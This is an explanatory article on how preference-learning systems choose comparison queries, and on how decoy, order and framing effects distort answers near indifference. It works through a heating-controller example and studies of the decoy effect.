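# Informative preference queries and context effects near indifference

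## What a preference query records and what context does to it

A preference query shows a user two or more options and records which one they choose. Designers use these queries when a system has to serve several objectives and nobody can say in advance how much each should count. The system infers the user's trade-offs from the choices and then acts on them. This method assumes that choices reflect the value of the options, but sometimes they also depend on the presence of a third option, the order of the options, or the wording. A context effect is a change in choice caused by such a factor rather than by the options' own value. Context effects might matter most when a user finds the options about equally good, and systems that select questions by how informative the answers should be tend to ask more questions about such options.

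### Why a system asks for comparisons

A heating controller, a reservoir gate or a treatment planner follows a policy, a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. With one objective, policies can be ranked from worst to best. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that with two objectives, the scores alone often order policies only partially, because one policy can score higher on the first objective and lower on the second. Ranking such policies requires knowing how a user trades the objectives against each other. In the simplest case, objective weights describe this trade-off. They are numbers that represent how much the user values each objective relative to the others. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives each policy a single value for that user.

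The system shows the user candidate policies, or their results, and the user says which is better, so nobody has to set the weights directly. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers who guess the weights, adjusting a reward formula until the behaviour looks acceptable, try only a few of the possible weightings and make a decision that belongs to someone else (for a reservoir, perhaps a government). Users find it hard to state the weights themselves. In the guide's example of planning a journey, a traveller can easily say how much cost and travel time matter to them, but has more trouble with comfort and reliability. A designer can't settle the weights once for everybody either, since, as *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) points out, they vary with the user and the task.

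Feedback that doesn't look like a comparison can still be modelled as one. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) work on brachytherapy for cervical cancer, which places the radiation source inside the body. A clinician may want more than 95% of the tumour covered while the bladder receives less than 601 centigrays, but cannot search through every possible plan while the patient is under anaesthesia. The system shows a small set of plans, and the clinician adjusts one target or limit. The system treats that adjustment as an implied ranking of the plans and updates its estimate of the weights.

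### The heating example

Shann and Seuken, in *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid*, designed a thermostat for homes with changing electricity prices and tested it in simulation. They define the user's utility as the monetary value of the indoor temperature minus the cost of reaching it, and the thermostat has to learn how the user trades comfort for money. It prompts the user for a temperature at most once a day. A controller that prompts for comparisons instead makes a convenient example because every quantity can be measured in euros.

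Suppose the controller offers two policies. The warmer one provides q more comfortable hours a week and costs c euros a week more. This user truly values a comfortable hour at 2 euros. The objective weights are then 2 for an hour and 1 for a euro. (Hayes and colleagues scale weights to sum to 1, which would turn these into two thirds and one third; the trade-off is the same.) The utility gap is the difference in value, for this user, between the two options of a query:

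gap = 2q − c

For a person who values each extra hour at 2 euros, five extra hours for 7 euros leave a utility gap of 3 euros in favour of the warmer policy, and at 10 euros there is no gap. A query is a close call when the utility gap is near zero for the person who answers it. The controller has no access to the person's value per hour, so it can only estimate whether a query is a close call.

Two options can be close in utility and still differ a lot on each objective. One extra hour for 2 euros and ten extra hours for 20 euros both have a utility gap of zero, but the second pair differs ten times as much on each objective. Trade-off size here means how much the options differ on the separate objectives, regardless of the utility gap.

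Most models of choice use the gap and ignore trade-off size. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that includes trade-off size. The user can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable because the objectives conflict. In the model, the chance of "incomparable" grows with the spread between the value differences on the separate objectives. In the heating example, those differences are +2 and −2 euros for the small pair and +20 and −20 for the large one, so the large pair draws more "incomparable" answers although neither pair has a gap. A query with only two answers could not distinguish equivalence from incomparability, because the user would choose at random in both cases.

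### From the gap to an answer, and back

People don't answer perfectly consistently, so a learner needs a rule for how often a user with given weights would choose each option. The usual rule is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, which Drago and colleagues describe as the most common one in learning from comparisons. The chance of choosing an option rises with the utility gap along an S-shaped curve:

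P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap))

Here the gap is the value of A minus the value of the other option. The answer precision β sets how sharply choices follow the gap. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and when β is large the user nearly always picks the better option. The heating user has β = 1 per euro. With a gap of 1 euro, they choose the better policy 73% of the time, compared with 95% for a user with β = 3. When the gap is zero, the model gives each option a 50% chance for any β.

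The learner uses this rule to infer the weights from the user's choices. In the standard procedure, which *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) follows, a user picks one of two recorded behaviours. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that pick for any candidate set of weights, and the system looks for the weights that make the recorded picks most likely. Other systems keep a probability for every candidate set and update them all by Bayes' rule after each answer.

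In an example of a single step of the second kind, the controller starts with three candidate values of an hour, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 euros, which it considers equally likely. It offers four extra hours for 8 euros, and the user takes the warmer policy. The gap would be −2, 0 or +2 euros under the three candidates, so the model gives that answer a chance of 12%, 50% or 88%. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities, which are 8% for 1.5 euros, 33% for 2 euros and 59% for 2.5 euros. One answer has shifted the estimate a good deal, even though the user, whose true value is 2, was equally likely to choose either option. This is not a defect in itself, because the next such answer may well go the other way, and over many answers the errors tend to cancel.

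They cancel only if the coin is fair.

### Decoys, order and wording

Suppose the controller adds a third policy that is as comfortable as the warmer one but costs 3 euros more. This policy is a decoy, an added option that is clearly worse than one of the original options (here the warmer policy) but not the other (the cooler policy, which is cheaper but less comfortable). If adding it makes people choose the warmer policy over the cooler one more often, that is a decoy effect. The usual extension of the logistic choice model to three options rules this out, because it makes each option's probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. Decoys may not work outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect typically disappears when people experience the product or see an attribute in a picture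 instead of a number.

With an order effect, a user may choose the warmer policy a little more often when they read it first than when they read it second.

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a user's response. For example, "ten euros more a week" and "520 euros more a year" are the same cost, but a user might accept the first and balk at the second.

These influences have nothing obvious in common, so it helps to put them in one currency. A context push is the size of a context effect expressed as an equivalent change in the utility gap. In the heating example the controller always shows the warmer policy first, and being first adds a push of 0.4 euros. The user then answers just as they would without any order effect if the warmer policy were 40 cents cheaper:

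P(warmer) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (2q − c + 0.4)))

For an offer of five extra hours, the formula gives these figures.

| Extra cost (euros a week) | Utility gap (euros) | Chooses warmer, no push | Chooses warmer, shown first | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 | 26.9% | 35.4% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 |
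| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.6 |

The same push moves a close call by about ten points and a clear case by hardly any. The table assumes a push of 0.4 euros at every gap, so this difference comes from the shape of the curve, which is steepest in the middle. It doesn't prove that context dominates close calls. Only experiments can show whether real pushes grow near indifference, shrink there, or depend on the size of the trade-off.

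The table shows that random noise and the push from context are different kinds of error. If users like this one were asked the zero-gap query a thousand times, about 599 answers would favour the warmer policy, compared with 500 without the push. Another ten thousand answers would only make the estimate of 59.9% more precise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes the same distinction for the human judgments used to train language models, where aggregation deals with random noise but the usual corrections for independent noise do not remove the structured errors caused by framing and context. In the controller's case, the excess of warmer answers looks like a preference for warmth. A learner that accounted for the push would give those answers less weight, and the single answer in the earlier calculation would have raised the probability of 2.5 euros to 54% instead of 59%.

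It is sometimes unclear whether an influence counts as context. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which subjects judged which of two short behaviour segments showed better behaviour. Two groups also saw a statistic beside each segment, with no instruction to use it, and their preferences moved towards that statistic (p < 0.01 for both groups). The statistic may have biased them, but it was also information about the segments, so it may have helped them understand what they were judging. Calling the effect a bias assumes that their proper answer was the one they would have given without the statistic.

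### Revealed and constructed preferences

The heating example assumes such an answer. The user *truly* values an hour at 2 euros, the choice reveals that value with some noise, and bias is any systematic difference between the recorded value and 2. Economists have traditionally seen preferences this way. On this view, a rational user's preference should stay the same however the options are described and however the question is asked, and if it changes, the measurement has gone wrong.

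Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, collects the evidence for a different view, that people often build a preference while answering. The best-known studies use pairs of gambles. In one, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24, while the second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise lost 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the first. Slovic adds that calling this "overpricing" does not imply that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake.

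Another of his results bears directly on close calls. Participants first adjusted pairs of options until they valued both equally. When they chose between the matched options in a later session, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute. In the heating example, a user might adjust the price and say that 10 euros for five extra hours is exactly even, but then choose the warmer policy well over half the time when offered that deal, because comfort matters most to them. The matching answer would indicate a close call, but the choices would not, and the logistic model would put the value of an hour above 2 euros. A controller that asks for prices and one that asks for comparisons could therefore learn different weights from the same person, even without a decoy or trick of wording.

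If preferences are constructed, there may be no context-free value to record, only answers that differ between contexts. Suppose being listed first is worth the same 0.4 euros to the cooler policy. The user is then indifferent to five extra hours at 10.40 euros in one layout and at 9.60 euros in the other. On the revealed view, both answers are wrong and the true value is 10 euros. On the constructed view, the 80-cent difference is the entire finding, and a designer who settles on 10 euros has adopted a convention, though probably a sensible one. "Bias" on the constructed view can only mean that the answers depend on something the designer has decided should not count.

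Neither view has to hold for everyone. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated the reversals. Someone who has paid the heating bill for ten winters may well know what a warm hour is worth to them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise place answers on a continuum. Settled preferences, at one end, stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings and predict what people do. Answers at the other end have no preference behind them. For example, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Between these ends, they accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a system can defensibly learn from, provided the variation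 reflects considerations that matter to the person. They do not want a model to learn variation that follows surface wording or presentation order.

Whichever view of preference fits the user, the designer of the heating controller therefore needs to know how far the recorded value of an hour is from the value the controller should act on, and whether different questions would have brought the two closer. The value to act on may be a true 2 euros or a figure that stays stable across layouts and wordings.

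## Where the selection criteria place their questions

A person will answer only a limited number of questions about heating, so the controller must choose which offers to present. It scores each candidate query by how much information the answer is expected to give, asks the highest-scoring one, updates its estimate and repeats, so the choice of score determines which offers the user sees. Planning several questions ahead would be better in principle, but Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) plan one question at a time in *Asking Easy Questions*, noting that finding the best sequence is in general NP-hard (too slow to compute for problems of realistic size).

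### Uncertainty sampling and volume removal

Uncertainty sampling means choosing the query whose answer the learner can predict least well. The learner works out the chance of an answer under each candidate set of weights and averages these chances over its current beliefs. With two options, the answer is least predictable when the average P is 50%. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

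Entropy is 1 bit when the predicted probability of a yes is 50%, and it falls to 0 as either answer becomes certain. The earlier offer of four extra hours for 8 euros scores 1 bit, because the average prediction is 50% across the three candidate values of an hour, which give 12%, 50% and 88%. At 5 euros the average rises to 89% and the score drops to 0.49 bits.

Some systems count the votes of multiple models instead. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, train several neural networks on the same answers, take the fraction p that rank the first option higher, and score the query by p(1 − p). This "disagreement" score is also highest when the networks split evenly.

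Volume removal starts from the Bayesian update itself. Before the learner rescales the candidates' new probabilities to sum to 1, their total is less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. If the user takes the warmer policy at 8 euros, the total falls from 1 to one half. The criterion selects the query with the largest expected shortfall:

expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

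The sum runs over the possible answers, and each P is again an average over the learner's beliefs. With two options, the sum equals 2P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. For pairs, volume removal and uncertainty sampling therefore rank all queries in the same order.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with identical options maximizes this score. With K options, the squared choice probabilities sum to at least 1/K, so the volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. Identical options reach that limit because the user picks each with probability 1/K, whatever the user's weights are. In the heating example, offering the same policy twice halves the probability of every candidate, which removes half the volume, but rescaling then returns every probability to its original value.

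According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method has been useful because the search for the best query rarely reaches the true maximum. It gets stuck at local maxima, where the queries may be informative but are often hard to answer. In the paper's example, a robot that clears plates must learn how fast to move, starting with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To halve this range, the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody watching could tell apart.

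### Subtracting the user's own uncertainty

An even split in the learner's prediction can arise in two ways. The candidates may disagree, each confident of a different answer, or they may all agree that the user will toss a coin. Only the disagreement can teach the learner anything. Information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights from one answer, separates the two:

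information gain = H(average P) − average of H(P under each candidate)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the user's own uncertainty while answering, averaged over the weights they might hold. Shin and colleagues credit this form of the criterion to a 2011 paper on active learning by Houlsby and colleagues. Bıyık and colleagues then interpreted the second term as how difficult the question is for a person, and showed that volume removal lacks this term.

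| Chance of choosing the first option under equally likely candidates | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | User's expected uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under every candidate (identical options) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 12%, 50% and 88% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 55% and 45% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Uncertainty sampling gives all four queries the same score. Information gain ranks the pair of confident, opposed predictions first and the identical options last, with a score of zero. The row with three candidates, the offer of four hours for 8 euros, can be used to check the formula. Three equally likely candidates have 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After either answer, the learner assigns them probabilities of 8%, 33% and 59%, or the same values in reverse order, which leaves 1.27 bits. The difference matches the formula's result of 0.32 bits.

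The user's uncertainty in this formula is the learner's prediction, however, so a query can be easy under every hypothesis the learner holds and still be a close call for the user. Suppose the controller considers only two values for an hour, 1.5 and 2.5 euros, and offers six extra hours for 12 euros. The gap is −3 euros under the first value and +3 under the second. In both cases the controller predicts that the user will choose one option with about 95% probability, so it expects an easy question. But the user in the running example values an hour at 2 euros, so the actual gap is zero.

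### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated robot tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. They simulated users with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights and used each criterion to select queries from 500,000 candidates. They measured progress by how closely the learned weights pointed in the direction of the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, and the difference was largest in the early questions. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than randomly chosen queries did, so most of the difference in difficulty between the two criteria seems to come from volume removal selecting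 near-ties.

These simulated users answered according to the same logistic choice model that the criterion uses to predict their answers. Their choices had no decoy or order effects, so the test shows that the criterion works when its model of the user is right, but not how well it works when those effects are present.

The user study had 15 participants for the simulated car and the tossing machine and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants first ranked the task's features, to make their answers more consistent. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. After every question, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice had been easy, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced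 more pairs that they could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing machine. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared behaviours optimized for the weights each method had learned, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

Participants in this study found questions near indifference harder and liked the result of the other questions better. But the samples are small, and ratings of ease don't measure error, since nobody knows the participants' true weights. Fifteen questions per criterion also cover only the start of learning, where the simulations showed the clearest benefit.

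Some later systems have adopted information gain. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), derives versions for reward functions that are not weighted sums and for mixtures of several reward functions. Shin and colleagues compared information gain with disagreement among an ensemble of networks on five benchmark tasks, and disagreement did best on three. On a small maze, for example, disagreement reached 93.5% of the performance obtained with the true reward, against 89.2% for information gain. Information gain did best on a kitchen task. On a traffic task random queries beat both, although Shin and colleagues claim in their closing discussion that disagreement outperforms random queries on all five. Each result averages only three runs, and the labels came from a program that always chose the option with the higher true reward. No question is hard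 for such a labeller, so the comparison could not show the benefit of avoiding hard questions, which information gain is designed to do.

The brachytherapy system of Chen and colleagues selects plans to show so that the best one shown is as close as possible to the best one available, averaged over the clinician's possible weights and limits. A query has to include a good treatment plan as well as be informative, and even splits are not part of the criterion.

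### Why the advantage shrinks

As answers accumulate, the remaining candidates become more similar. Suppose the controller has narrowed the value of an hour to either 1.967 or 2.033 euros and again offers six hours for 12 euros. The gap is now −0.2 or +0.2 euros, and the predictions are 45% and 55%. The information gain is 0.007 bits, about a hundredth of what the same offer yielded when the candidates were 1.5 and 2.5. Selecting by information gain can no longer produce an easy question, because any price that separates the two candidates lies near the user's point of indifference.

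A short derivation shows what it selects instead. Let p be the chance of choosing the first option under the current best estimate, d the list of differences between the options on the separate objectives, and Σ the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Across the candidates, the utility gap then has variance dᵀΣd. The S-shaped curve that turns gaps into probabilities has slope βp(1 − p), so the predicted probabilities have a variance of about β²p²(1 − p)²dᵀΣd. Information gain measures how far the average of the entropies falls below the entropy of the average. For a narrow spread, this shortfall is half the variance times the curvature of the entropy function, which is 1/(p(1 − p) ln 2). One factor of p(1 − p) cancels:

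information gain ≈ β² p(1 − p) dᵀΣd / (2 ln 2)

With β = 1, p = 0.5 and a gap that varies by 0.2 either way, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.04 / 1.386, or 0.007 bits, as before. For predictions of 95% and 5%, it would give about 1.6 bits, but a two-way answer can carry at most 1 bit. The formula therefore holds only once the posterior (the learner's updated belief about the weights) is narrow.

In the heating example, only the value of an hour is unknown. If its remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of s euros, dᵀΣd is q²s² for an offer of q hours. Information gain is therefore higher when the price cancels the benefit of the extra hours, which brings p(1 − p) to its maximum of 0.25, and when the offer includes more hours, which raises q². With s at 5 cents, one hour for 2 euros yields 0.00045 bits and ten hours for 20 euros yields 0.045, a hundred times as much. Ten hours for 15 euros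 leaves a gap of 5 euros and yields about a thirty-eighth of what the same hours yield at 20. So information gain favours large trade-offs that nearly cancel for this user, whereas uncertainty sampling gives the one-hour and ten-hour offers the same score.

If the controller sets the price by its own estimate, the options differ in value to the user by q times the error in that estimate. Early on, when s is 50 cents, offering five hours at the predicted point of indifference typically leaves a gap of about 2.50 euros, and the user finds the choice easy. When s is 5 cents, the typical gap is 25 cents. The controller could restore the larger gap by offering fifty hours for 100 euros, provided the user's answer precision stays at 1 per euro when the stakes are ten times higher. The logistic choice model assumes this, but Drago and colleagues' model predicts more answers of "incomparable" for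 such pairs. In many applications, physical limits also keep the controller from enlarging the options, so it can only ask questions near indifference.

Even the early advantage depends on how people make mistakes. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) assumes that a user has a definite favourite in every query and that noise corrupts the answer at a rate that does not depend on the utility gap. Suppose this user reports the true favourite 90% of the time. Every query that divides the learner's beliefs evenly then yields 1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits, whether the gap is 3 euros or 3 cents. The user's expected uncertainty is the same for all pairs, so after subtracting it, information gain ranks queries just as uncertainty sampling does. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second would be an excellent question, although offering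 the same option twice would still be worthless, because a fixed rule breaks ties and the learner knows the answer in advance.

The two noise models also differ in what has been proved about choosing questions one at a time. Pallone and colleagues prove that, under their model, the greedy policy reduces entropy as much as any policy can, for any number of questions. For the logistic model, *Asking Easy Questions* claimed that greedy information gain comes close to the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) drops that claim, because the proof requires diminishing returns to hold even when each question depends on earlier answers, and information gain doesn't guarantee this. A designer who expects errors to concentrate near indifference has good reason to prefer information gain, but has no guarantee about the whole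 sequence of questions.

### The factor that information and context share

A small context push of b euros changes the probability of the answer by about βp(1 − p)b, which is the slope times the push. For a fixed number of hours, information gain also contains the factor p(1 − p), so the information gain and the effect of the push are both largest where the user is indifferent. The table applies this to five extra hours, for a controller whose estimate is centred on the user's true value of 2 euros with a standard deviation of 5 cents.

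| Extra cost (euros) | Utility gap (euros) | p(1 − p) | Information gain (bits) | Change from a push of 0.4 euros (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.0113 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.0089 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.0047 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.0020 | 1.5 |

From the first row to the last, the information falls to less than a fifth of its initial value and the effect of the push to less than a sixth. The worry about close calls arises because the two are high together. The learner can learn about the weights from an answer because a small change in the weights would change that answer, and so would a small change in the gap from any other source, such as the push.

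The ratio of the two quantities contains no p. To a first approximation, a controller that retreats from indifference gives up information as fast as it gains protection. At a gap of 2 euros each answer is less than half as sensitive to the push, but the controller needs more than twice as many answers to learn the same amount. (What a push does to the learned weights is a separate calculation.)

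Questions that are equally sensitive to context can carry different amounts of information if their trade-offs differ in size. The effect of the push depends only on the gap, while information grows with the square of the number of hours. At a gap of zero, being listed first moves the answer by 9.9 percentage points both for one hour at 2 euros and for ten hours at 20 euros, but the ten-hour question carries a hundred times as much information. Information gain would therefore select the ten-hour question. Uncertainty sampling might select either, and if it selects the one-hour question, the controller gets a hundredth of the information with the same sensitivity to context. This comparison assumes that the push is 0.4 euros in both cases. If being listed first were worth ten times as much in the larger trade-off, the ten-hour question would lose much of its advantage.

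### When the answer precision is unknown

All of this assumes that β, the consistency of the user's choices, is known. Answers at a gap of zero carry no information about β, so a learner that asks only such questions cannot estimate it. The learner also has to ask some questions with a clear favourite and measure how often the user picks the other option.

When the chance of a response follows a logistic curve with an unknown position and slope, as in trials that record whether an insect survives a given dose, a standard choice is the D-optimal design, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about both. It divides the observations equally between two points. In the heating example, these are two prices for the same five hours, one on each side of indifference. If β times the gap is x at the lower price and −x at the higher one, the precision of the joint estimate grows with x·p(1 − p). As the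 prices move away from indifference, x increases and p(1 − p) decreases, and their product peaks at x = 1.5434, where the response probabilities are 17.6% and 82.4%.

*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) both give these figures. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) traces the result to Kalish and Rosenberger (1978) and uses it in educational testing to choose which examinees should try a new test question. Kanninen's *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (2002) derives D-optimal designs for choices among several options, using one attribute to set the response probabilities. The controller can use price for this. With β = 1, it would offer five hours at 8.46 euros and at 11.54 euros, with predicted acceptance rates of about 82% at the lower price and 18% at the higher.

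Asking there reduces the influence of context without removing it. If the warmer policy always comes first, the push of 0.4 euros adds 5.1 points at the lower price and 6.6 at the higher one, compared with 9.9 at indifference. Asking there also slows learning about the value of an hour. At 18% or 82%, p(1 − p) is 0.145, so if β were known, each answer would carry 58% as much information about that value as an answer at indifference.

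The design is also only locally optimal, so a designer must already know roughly what the experiment is meant to find out. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* works through three sets of parameter values and finds the best points at 3.09, 1.54 and 0.77 units from the centre. These are the distances in euros the controller would need for users with a β of 0.5, 1 and 2. *The Statistical Compass* therefore recommends checking the design against other plausible values. For a laboratory that can make 80 observations and might otherwise spread them evenly over eight doses, it proposes the two-point design as a follow-up, once a first curve is available.

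Whether a preference learner should move to 18% and 82% depends on what it needs β for. *Asking Easy Questions* describes two ways to extend information gain to an unknown β. A learner can average the information about the weights over the possible values of β, and for a narrow posterior this still puts the questions at indifference. Or it can count information about the weights and about β together, which is quicker to compute but spends some questions on a number that nobody wanted for its own sake. Under the joint criterion the earlier formula gains a term:

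information gain ≈ p(1 − p)(β²q²s² + gap²t²) / (2 ln 2)

Here t is the standard deviation of the learner's uncertainty about β, which the formula treats as independent of the uncertainty about the value of an hour. The new term is zero at indifference and grows with the gap. It moves the best question away from indifference once t exceeds β²qs/2. For five hours, β = 1 and an uncertainty of 5 cents about the value of an hour, that threshold is 0.125. A controller whose estimate of β is accurate to within about 12% would keep asking about close calls, while one with a less accurate estimate would first ask some questions to which the user has a clear answer.

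## How strongly a decoy moves a close choice

The heating example assumes a push of 0.4 euros. Studies of decoys offer a way to check this assumption, because researchers have measured the decoy effect since the early 1980s and have argued about whether it is strongest near indifference. A decoy needs a menu of at least three options, so the evidence applies directly to systems that show several plans at once, such as the brachytherapy planner, but only by analogy to a controller that offers pairs.

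### The original experiment

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each option had two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. To help the cheaper beer (the target) against the more expensive one (the competitor), the experimenters added a decoy that also cost $1.80 but was rated 40, so nobody should prefer it to the target.

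Nearly all models of choice at the time obeyed a condition called regularity, under which adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability that people choose an option already on it. The decoys violated this condition in 18 of 24 cases. On average, the target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. Starting from an even split, a push of 0.37 euros would shift the heating user's answers by the same amount, so the assumed push of 0.4 euros is at least realistic.

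A preference learner relies on a stronger condition than regularity. If a decoy took all its share from the competitor, the target's share would stay the same and regularity would hold, but the odds between the two would change, and preferences inferred from those odds with the logistic choice model would be wrong. Castillo notes that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two effects, only one of which violates regularity.

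The effect depended on which attributes of the decoy were worse than the target's. Decoys worse on the target's weak attribute, like the beer rated 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys worse on its strong attribute, like a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, raised it by 4 points, which was not significant, and decoys worse on both raised it by 8. Lowering the decoy's rating further, to 30, did not increase the 13-point effect.

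The results also allow a rough check on whether closer contests gave larger effects.

| Product | Split without a decoy | Average gain for the target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 44–56 | 13.0 |
| Beer | 43–57 | 10.0 |
| Restaurants | 30–70 | 10.5 |
| Film | 24–76 | 3.8 |
| Lotteries | 75–25 | 2.0 |
| Television sets | 75–25 | 16.0 |

The gain averaged 11.5 points for the two most even splits and 8.1 for the other four, but the largest gain came from a 75–25 split. These six results cannot establish whether decoys move close choices more, because each gain is based on four groups of 33 to 40 students and has a standard error of about 4 points, and the products used different mixtures of decoys.

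### The exchange of 2014

Three decades later, two groups reported in the same journal issue that they often could not produce the effect. *The Limits of Attraction* covers 19 studies, each with between 68 and 681 respondents, in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose between film sequels. The decoy's effect on the target's share ranged from a 5-point gain to a 28-point loss. The only significant change was in the wrong direction, with a third brand of bottled water cutting the target's share from 70% to 52%. Yang and Lynn (2014) report in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* that 91 attempts across 23 product classes produced 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power.

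Huber, Payne and Puto argued in *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect* that a decoy does little to someone who already clearly prefers the target or the competitor. Context matters, they argued, when preferences are weak because the options are unfamiliar or equally good. An experimenter who wants to find the effect should therefore start from options that split the respondents evenly.

This advice combines the claim that decoys have a larger effect on weak preferences with the statistical fact that an effect is easier to detect when choices are evenly split. Suppose a decoy always adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the target. If 50% of people chose the target without the decoy, 59.9% would choose it with the decoy, and an experimenter would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 90% chose it without the decoy, the share would rise only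 to 93.1%, and the experimenter would need about 1,300 people in each group. Experimenters would therefore detect more effects at even splits even if the closeness of the choice didn't change the decoy's effect on the log-odds.

The failed studies did not show the effect even when choices were close to evenly split. In 11 of the 19 reported in *The Limits of Attraction*, the target's share without the decoy was between 40% and 60%. Adding the decoy lowered that share by an average of 4 points, partly because some people chose the decoy itself. The same experimenters did find the effect with gambles that divided people very unevenly. When they stated the chance of winning as a number, a decoy raised the share of a risky gamble from 14% to 28%, and in a second study from 21% to 37%. When they drew the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26% and from 34% to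 35%.

Later work suggests that decoys work when people perceive the attributes as amounts, which is easy with numbers but also possible with pictures. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed 1,456 people photographs of olive oil bottles. Without a decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle. When the photographs included a bottle of the same size and price but with less oil, 69.9% did. In experiments with attributes such as colour, which have no natural scale of more and less, the decoy instead hurt the option it resembled. Brendl and colleagues preregistered their predictions and sample sizes for nearly all the experiments, and tested each kind of attribute with several thousand adults. A heating controller that states hours and euros gives people the amounts that decoys seem to need, but a robot that shows recorded movements may not.

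### Earlier choices and later context effects

A preference learner asks the same person many questions about the same attributes, so it matters whether earlier choices protect people from context effects. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, had students choose once in each of six product categories, either from a pair or from a pair plus a decoy. After a break, everyone chose in the same categories from menus with an added middle option. People tend to favour middle options because they look like compromises, which is another context effect. Students who had first chosen from pairs took the middle option 47% of the time, about as often as a control group with no earlier choices (49%). Those who had first chosen from menus with decoys took it only 31% of the time.

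Practice on plain pairs thus gave no protection here, although one choice per category is very little practice. Shen and Liu conclude that the decoys helped students learn how much each attribute mattered to them. As evidence, they report that 28% of later choices were compromises among students who had chosen the dominating option, against 40% among students who had chosen the same option from a pair. But the students' own first choices determined who was in the first group, and better memory for those choices could explain the result in this experiment. The decoys hardly changed the first-session choices themselves, in which the option that the decoy was meant to help took 51% of choices with the decoy present and 49% without it. The experiment also did not measure how close the options were for each student beforehand, so it cannot show how the stability of a preference relates to the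 size of the gap.

### An even split does not make anyone indifferent

A crowd may split 50–50 between cola and lemon-lime because half love one and half love the other, even though nobody finds the choice close. Experiments that compare shares between groups cannot distinguish this crowd from one in which everybody is undecided.

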